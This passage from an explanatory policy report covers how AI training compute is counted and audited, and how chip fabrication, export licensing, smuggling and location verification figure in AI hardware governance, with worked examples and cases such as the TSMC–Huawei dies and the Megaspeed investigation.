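| Failed experiments that taught the researchers something | Exclude | Exclude |
| Building one mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models | Count the training of all ten | Count only the largest |

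The difference in the last row can change the total tenfold. If each of the ten models took 10²⁵ operations to train, the combined model would count as at least 10²⁶ operations under the Commission's rule and 10²⁵ under the proposal. Erben and colleagues argue that combining models does not necessarily produce new abilities. They acknowledge that a company could use their rule to hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of companies doing so.

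The two sources also disagree about synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data because it resembles any other dataset and because an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced it. They admit that this fits poorly with the EU's AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count.

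The simple formula can miss most of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and a scoring system determines which attempts it should learn from. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If the model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from one, it uses 20 operations on writing for every 6 on learning. The formula would count only the 6, missing over three-quarters of the total.

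The gap can be much larger. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Reinforcement learning was until recently a small part of training language models, but DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after initial training. Erben and colleagues write that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

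The hardware method does capture all this work, as long as the work runs on machines whose use the developer can measure. But the method cannot easily separate the operations that count from those that don't. For example, if one chip handles two jobs at once, its utilization figure covers both.

Leaving out failed experiments also makes a model's official total smaller than the amount of compute its developer needed. The smaller total is reasonable for judging the model, but less useful for estimating what a rival would need to develop a similar one or for checking whether a company has used all its chips the way it claims.

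### Checking a reported total

Nobody outside the company measures these totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all three rely on companies' self-reported figures.

An auditor can still compare the two estimates. Meta used 16,384 H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a normal length for a training run. If a company said it used the same chips for the same 68 days but reported only 10²⁴ operations, those figures would imply a utilization of about 1%. A company is unlikely to waste so much expensive hardware, so the auditor would have good reason to doubt the reported total.

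Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because companies are less secretive about their chips than about their models and training data. However, they advise against demanding a log from every chip, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Averages for the whole cluster would be more practical.

Averages would not expose every false report. A company that owns its data center could say that it used 20% of its compute for training and the rest to serve customers, when the whole site was training one model. It could also describe the stages of one large training run as several unrelated small ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises both possibilities and proposes that chips keep a log of their operations. The log would include a digital fingerprint of any data brought in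 from outside, so that a company could not disguise earlier work by moving the results from one cluster to another. A log covering a million sources of data would take up only about 30 megabytes. The proposal is a design sketch, and it would not cover chips that lack the feature.

### From a threshold to a training run

The same formulas can convert a limit on chips into a limit on training. A BIS rule of November 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries if those companies receive more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

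Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives about 758 chips. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives their combined speed at 16 bits, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. At 40% utilization, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could complete 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The table shows how long different clusters would take to reach 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the two totals that appear most often in AI laws. All the figures are based on 16-bit numbers and an assumed 40% utilization.

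| Cluster | H100s | Operations per second (peak) | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| Rough limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 days | 10 months |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 | 16,384 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 18 days | 6 months |
| Threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 101,000 | 10²⁰ | 3 days | 29 days |

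Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will take more than a year. A company limited to 12,000,000 TPP would therefore have trouble training a model with 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits. But training at 8 bits would cut the time to a little over six months if utilization stayed the same. The chips' TPP would not change, because TPP adjusts for bit length, whereas the Commission's guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

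Both approaches are reasonable. TPP is meant to describe hardware, and a chip should not score higher simply because it can work with less precise numbers. A training total is meant to indicate what a model can do, and models trained with the same number of operations perform about equally well at 16 and 32 bits. The difference is harmless as long as anyone converting between the two units states the number format.

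Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a far higher threshold. It required cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second whose network connections exceeded 100 gigabits per second. That speed is about 133 times the total speed allowed by 12,000,000 TPP. The first cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in July 2024, had a 16-bit speed just under 10²⁰ operations per second. The gap between the thresholds makes sense because the order was meant to reveal exceptionally large clusters, while the 2026 rule limits what particular customers can use.

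The satellite row is more worrying for an inspector, because a hidden cluster of that size could train a model with 10²⁵ operations in a month.

### What the unit leaves out

Two chips with the same TPP can differ in how fast they read from memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, but its memory is over 40% faster. Faster memory is especially useful for running a finished model, because the chip reads the parameters again for each new piece of text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) pairs a TPP limit with one on memory bandwidth, which suggests that the agency no longer considers TPP enough by itself.

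TPP also doesn't account for networking. A thousand chips in one building have the same total TPP as a thousand scattered around the world, but the scattered chips would be much harder to use for a single training run. In October 2023, BIS stopped using interconnect speed to decide which chips to restrict, while Executive Order 14110 included network speed in its definition of a large cluster. The two decisions are largely consistent, because chips with slower connections had turned out to be good enough for training, but thousands of chips still need a fast network to work as one machine.

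Peak speed doesn't reflect the quality of the software either. With the same chips and time, a team that achieves 60% utilization completes three times as many operations as one at 20%. Good engineering can also limit the damage from faulty hardware. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures reduced utilization by only an estimated 1%.

Finally, how much an operation adds to a model's abilities depends on the data and the training method. Erben and colleagues describe a small model with 1.3 billion parameters that answered 45% of a set of school math problems correctly. Further training on high-quality synthetic data raised this to 68% and took only about 2% as many operations as the original training.

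Models can also improve without further training. Some recent ones, beginning with OpenAI's o1, give better answers when they use more computation on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing legal thresholds do not cover this computation.

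## Chip fabrication

An AI chip designer such as NVIDIA lays out a chip's tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and sends the layout file to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. A mask maker turns the layout into masks, patterned plates that work rather like stencils. Each layer of the chip needs at least one mask.

The foundry builds the layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the film. A chemical washes away part of the film, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the material below. Other machines add metal and insulation or change how well the silicon conducts. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, which usually takes three months or more.

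The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Older machines use light of 193 nanometers and can print such patterns only by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. The names foundries give their processes, such as "16 nanometer" or "7 nanometer", no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area.

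After the last layer is added, probes test each rectangular chip, or die, on the wafer, and a saw cuts the dies apart. A packaging company, or the foundry itself, then mounts one or more processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base with very fine wiring, so data can move quickly between them. This step, called advanced packaging, can also fail, so the finished package is tested again.

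### Who controls each step

Sastry and colleagues named chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a few companies dominate. Memory and advanced packaging now belong on that list. The shares below come from the market research firms TrendForce (foundries) and Counterpoint (memory), and from a Morgan Stanley forecast of how many wafers of advanced packaging NVIDIA would need in 2026.

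| Step | Suppliers and shares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 2026 |
| Contract chipmaking, all processes, by revenue | TSMC 70%, Samsung 7%, SMIC 5% | Second quarter of 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by shipments | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Advanced packaging for NVIDIA | TSMC about 86%, others about 14% | Forecast for 2026 |

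The 70% figure understates TSMC's importance to AI, because it includes revenue from older processes that many other companies offer. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading American AI chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has a small share of the world market but makes the processors for Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

### What outsiders can see

A leading-edge fab is very hard to hide. It costs well over $10 billion, takes years to build, and needs a large clean room with a steady supply of power and purified water. It also needs EUV machines, which can be traced. ASML sold fewer than 50 of them a year in 2024 and 2025. Each is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML for maintenance, so the company knows where they are.

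Fabs that rely on older lithography are easier to disguise because makers of ordinary chips buy the same equipment. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building a network of fabs under other companies' names. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of new plants in Shenzhen, but it relied on people who knew about the sites to link them to Huawei.

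Outsiders have even more trouble finding out what a fab is making. One production line can process wafers of phone chips and AI chips in the same week, and an observer outside the building can't tell which it is processing. The foundry knows far more, because it has the layout, the size of each die and the number of wafers ordered. Until recently, though, it generally took the customer's word for how fast the finished chip would run and who would use it.

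### TSMC dies in a Huawei processor

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when new US rules required a license. Four years later, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government.

The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to its Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

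Estimates of how many dies were made vary. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for Huawei's front companies. Lennart Heim put the number of dies matching Sophgo's design at nearly three million. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote of "millions" and blamed exports of unpackaged dies by fabricators like TSMC.

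The dies were unpackaged, and a foundry that ships bare dies doesn't see the memory that will sit beside them or how many will go into one processor, which are two of the clearest signs of an AI chip. TSMC had complete records of the wafers it had sold, but nobody at the fab uncovered the scheme. It was discovered from a finished product, after Huawei already had the dies.

### Refusing to make a chip

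Fabrication allows exclusion before there is any chip to smuggle, because a toolmaker can decline to sell a machine and a foundry can decline an order. Since 2019, the Dutch government has withheld the license that ASML needs to sell EUV lithography machines to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect that China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese company that obtains processor dies may still lack the memory to go with them.

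American rules reach foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because those foundries use American technology. The rules have much less effect on SMIC, which already owns older lithography machines and is willing to make chips for Huawei. The United States can therefore shut a Chinese designer out of the best fabs but not out of all of them.

A foundry also has to know which orders to refuse. Earlier US rules listed warning signs of restricted designs to help foundries do this, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But warning signs are of limited use if the customer lies. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that BIS was worried because some designers had misrepresented both the performance and the intended use of their chips, which left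 foundries unable to tell which export rules applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the foundry due diligence rule, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule shifts the burden of proof to the exporter. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted AI chip designed for data centers. The company needs a license unless it can overcome that presumption.

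The words "designed for data centers" matter because, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out, chips for other uses can avoid the worldwide license requirement. A phone processor would normally be one of those chips, but the presumption initially puts it in the same category as an H100.

The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be a company that BIS had approved or provisionally treated as authorized. The foundry could package the chip itself and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved outside packaging company could confirm the count. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

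A foundry can calculate a chip's transistor count without trusting the customer, because it knows both the die area and how many transistors its process fits into a square millimeter. It can't easily work out the chip's TPP from the layout alone.

But the transistor count is only a rough proxy for speed. NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, has 54 billion transistors, a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimeters. A chip that was exactly half an A100 would have 27 billion transistors and would pass the test. Its export would still be restricted, because its TPP of 2,496 and performance density of about 6.04 would exceed the limits of 1,600 and 5.92 that BIS introduced in 2023. But passing the test would remove the most obvious reason to examine the chip more closely.

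The foundry rule appeared in the last days of the Biden administration alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The House committee chairman complained that this left it unclear whether foundries could again ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

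### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, kept the presumption but made it harder for some designers to overcome. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, the change applies to designers that are based in certain countries or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. These are the countries on three US lists of countries of concern, including China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

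| Way to overcome the presumption | Designers in most countries | Designers in the listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved or authorized the designer | Available | Available |
| The foundry packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Available | Closed |
| An approved packaging company confirms the count | Available | Closed |

According to 이, the rule was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay below the transistor limit. For designers in the listed countries, the US government now judges the company instead of letting a private firm clear the chip, so half an A100 no longer passes just because it is under the limit. But the rule depends on knowing where a designer's parent company is, and a front company in an unlisted country can still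 use the transistor test if it hides its owners well enough.

Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs as new US rules close manufacturing* (2026) reports that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless customers obtained US licenses. That would leave most Chinese designers with 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also stopped some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that names Baidu's AI chip business and ByteDance as Samsung customers, but adds that the size of the halt is unconfirmed.

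This shows how quickly a concentrated industry can exclude a customer, and the harm this can do when the foundry can't tell dangerous orders from harmless ones. The 16-nanometer process is about a decade old, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag*, warns of effects on chips for phones, televisions and cars. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected Washington to license phone chips but thought the delays could seriously disrupt production.

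The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reduce these false alarms by approving more designers, if it has the staff to examine them. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to December 31, after which an applicant can count as authorized for 180 days. The November rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster), so BIS may still revise it.

### From wafers to finished chips

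A fab's output depends on how many wafers it processes, how many dies fit on a wafer, and how many dies and packages work:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and packaging yield is the fraction of packages that survive assembly. A hypothetical fab processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each finished chip contains two dies, each the size of the H100's die (814 square millimeters).

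A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 86 dies if none of it went to waste. But rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. With d for the wafer's diameter and A for the area of a die, engineers often use this approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

This gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer, so the fab makes 630,000 dies a month. If 60% of them work, 378,000 are good, enough for 189,000 pairs. If 90% of the pairs survive packaging, that leaves about 170,000 finished chips a month, or two million a year.

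If the fab had a less mature process, with a die yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%, the same wafers would produce about 71,000 chips a month. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers and the exact die size could still be wrong by a factor of 2.4.

Yield is especially hard to estimate for AI chips because their dies are large. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the chance that a die has none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of dies the size of a phone chip (one square centimeter) would be free of defects, compared with 44% of dies the size of an H100's. Doubling the defect density would lower these shares to 82% and 20%.

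Manufacturers salvage many imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, but the main version that NVIDIA sells uses only 132. Yield therefore depends partly on how many defects the seller will accept, and companies usually keep that secret. The foundry and its customer know the actual figures, and an inspector with access to their records could check those figures against the wafers bought, memory delivered and chips shipped.

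### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output without such access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a figure in June 2025. Bloomberg reported on Huawei's production plans that September, and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate the same month. Somala and Bye made theirs a year later.

| Source | Year of production | Estimate | What it covers |
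|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Ascend chips |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | About 300,000 | The Ascend 910C only |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | About 805,000 | All Ascend chips |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | About 600,000 | The Ascend 910C only |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascend chips |
| Somala and Bye | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips |

The estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. The 910C contains two dies, so if every Ascend chip were built that way, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. That is about half of Somala and Bye's figure, which is itself close to 1.6 million. In addition, Bloomberg's figures for 2026 were plans, and Huawei has since brought its schedule forward.

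The dies from TSMC probably explain more of the fourfold gap between Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025. Two to three million dies would make 1 to 1.5 million pairs. Allen reported that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would give Huawei roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips without any new wafers from SMIC. SemiAnalysis included this stockpile. Kessler did not explain what the official figure covered, but if it covered only what Chinese fabs could produce, both estimates could be roughly right.

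Memory is another source of uncertainty, because Huawei can't finish a chip without it and outsiders don't know exactly how much Huawei has stockpiled. Weak demand is unlikely to explain low figures. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

How much these errors matter depends on the question. Somala and Bye estimate that NVIDIA will make about 6 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and that its B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's best chip of the year. They put NVIDIA's total computing power at roughly 25 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as they estimate, NVIDIA's total would still be about 12 times as large.

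An inspector looking for hidden clusters would need much better numbers. A 20% error in the estimate of 1.5 million would amount to 300,000 chips. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so this would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 in the cluster xAI built in 2024.

### How fabrication rates

Fabrication rates medium for detectability. A government would almost certainly notice a new leading-edge fab, even one its owner tried to hide, because of the construction and EUV machines it requires. It is much less likely to notice that a legitimate fab is making chips for a forbidden customer, and the Huawei case suggests that a fab can make millions of dies this way before the government notices.

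Chip fabrication rates high on excludability if the foundry depends on technology from the United States or its allies. TSMC and Samsung stopped shipments within days of a new rule, and a designer they refuse has no equally good alternative. Excludability would be low if the United States tried to keep Huawei out of SMIC. The high rating also requires that the foundry know who the customer is, which is why BIS now wants to approve designers in many countries itself.

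Quantifiability is medium. A foundry can count its wafers and working dies almost exactly, and an auditor with access could confirm the totals, so quantifiability would be high for a fab that cooperates. Without that cooperation, analysts must guess the yield, the stockpiles and the share of wafers used for AI, and their estimates for the same year have differed by a factor of four.

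## AI chips: sales, licenses and smuggling

A finished AI chip is far easier to move than the fab that made it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, or about $37,000 each, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. To control AI chips, a government has to keep track of millions of small, valuable objects that may change hands several times.

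### From designer to user

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that each sale between the designer and the user is an opportunity for smuggling. Most chips that American companies sell abroad are also made abroad, so US officers have fewer chances to intercept them.

Every company in the chain keeps some records, but they cover only its own dealings.

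| Who has the chip | What the company normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How many chips it sold, to whom and at what price | Who ends up with chips sold to an intermediary |
| Server maker | Which chips went into each server, and who bought the server | Whether the buyer sold it on |
| Distributor or reseller | Its own supplier and its own customer | Any later sale |
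| User | Which chips it owns and where they are | Whether an earlier seller broke the rules |

An investigator can trace a chip's history by getting records from each company in turn. But the companies may be in several countries, and one forged invoice or dissolved reseller can end the search.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit C4ADS, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership data. It identified three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This method works without the cooperation of the companies involved, but it finds chips only after they have moved, and only where somebody filed a document.

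### Licenses for China

An export license is a government's permission for a particular sale. The United States has required one for sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Until recently, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse them.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X.

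The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and that its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese customer must guard the chips and screen anyone who would use them remotely.

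An independent laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before they are exported. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to come to the United States first, where officials can count them. The laboratory can confirm that a shipment contains H200s and not something faster, but not who will have the chips a year later.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Re-exports from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company might therefore get a license for H200s in Shanghai and be refused the same chips in Malaysia. This makes some sense as a way to know where the chips are, because BIS can see a direct sale more easily than one through intermediaries, though it looks backward as a way to keep them out of Chinese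 hands.

### Five more countries

In November 2026 BIS targeted intermediary countries with a new rule requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licenses.

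None of the five countries is under a US arms embargo, and most of their chip buyers are presumably legitimate. A license requirement forces the seller to name the buyer before the chips leave, when the government can still stop the shipment by refusing the license. After delivery, the government would first have to find the chips. However, honest buyers also have to wait for a license from BIS, which already has more work than its staff can handle. Smugglers may also move to a sixth country, in which case BIS would have to extend the list or start again.

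### When a government could refuse but doesn't

An H200 may be in a Chinese data center because American controls failed or because American officials approved the sale. Only the first case is evidence about excludability. The United States can stop NVIDIA from selling openly to China, but it has chosen to allow at least some H200 sales.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, a chip that the US government had approved for China only in limited quantities. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended foreign sales in general in a December statement to the Senate Banking Committee, saying that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that H200 sales to China will achieve this. They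 argue that the chips help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term, while China continues its push to replace American chips with its own. They wrote only a month after the rule, too early to see much effect on what Chinese companies buy.

China can also refuse chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. If all 600,000 chips left the United States under the January rule, NVIDIA must also have supplied at least 1.2 million H200s to American users, which BIS could check against the company's sales records.

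### How many chips do smugglers move?

Hardly anyone now disputes that smuggling happens. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The number of chips smuggled is much less certain. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, which give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

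Any estimate of this kind depends on an assumption about what investigators have missed:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that is known

If the known cases involved 100,000 chips and investigators had found half of all smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000. If they had found a tenth, it would be a million. Feldgoise uses the same two possibilities, 50% hidden and 90% hidden, to explain why the estimates are so uncertain. Counting the known chips more carefully cannot show which is closer to the truth, because that depends on the cases nobody has found.

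Investigators are also more likely to catch a smuggling scheme if it is large or careless, or if someone involved talks, so patterns among known cases may not hold for the rest. The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. A rise in prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased or that prosecutors have started looking harder.

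The 450,000 smuggled chips are about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and fewer than NVIDIA makes in an average month of 2026. But they are a substantial addition for China. If they were on average as powerful as an H100, they would provide at least 60% as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. That output is an estimated 1.5 million chips, each at most about half as powerful as an H100.

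### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws on NBC. This appears to be the Super Micro indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants set out replica servers for inspectors to find. The $2.5 billion figure also comes from the prosecutors, who still have to prove their case.

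At the roughly $37,000 per chip in the Russian case, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, or 15% of the 450,000 estimate. The real number could be quite different, because servers contain other expensive parts and chip prices vary a lot by model and buyer. But if the allegation is roughly right, a single group accounted for a large share of the trade, and catching a few such groups would noticeably reduce it.

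### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singaporean data center company that bought NVIDIA chips. Johnson writes that news reports put its deals with NVIDIA at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments, investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal.

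In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List because of concerns about diversion to China. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Shilov (2026) doubts that the listing covers everything. The listing restricts what suppliers may sell to the company, but it is an administrative measure, not a conviction. As of December 1 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and says it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. In his statement to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting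 chips and promised that NVIDIA would continue to look into it.

Singapore has also been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026) in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little, according to the Public Trust Tracker.

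The US government acted much more slowly than the supplier. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the request for records. The government took another seventeen months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and it still has not said publicly how many chips were involved or where they are. A supplier can stop selling quickly, but this affects only its own future sales.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

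Location verification could reduce the need to reconstruct a chip's history from invoices. In the most widely discussed version, a server sends the chip a timed message, or "ping", which Avellar and Grunewald recommended as a first check. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a limit on the distance:

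maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by 2 accounts for the message's trip out and back. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber.

| Reply time | Maximum distance through fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
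| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server, or within 600 if part of the route went by radio. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum, so the chip can't be in China.

A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip usually seems farther away than it is. If congestion slowed a reply from Singapore to 30 milliseconds, timing alone could not distinguish it from one sent from Hong Kong. A smuggler can also add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

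The precision depends on how close trusted servers are to the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory verification, says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). A single reply through fiber could guarantee that only if the whole exchange took no more than 0.8 milliseconds. Such precision would be useful in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, but it isn't necessary in Singapore.

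The check also relies on the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware, which has worked in small tests.

### Pings compared with inspections

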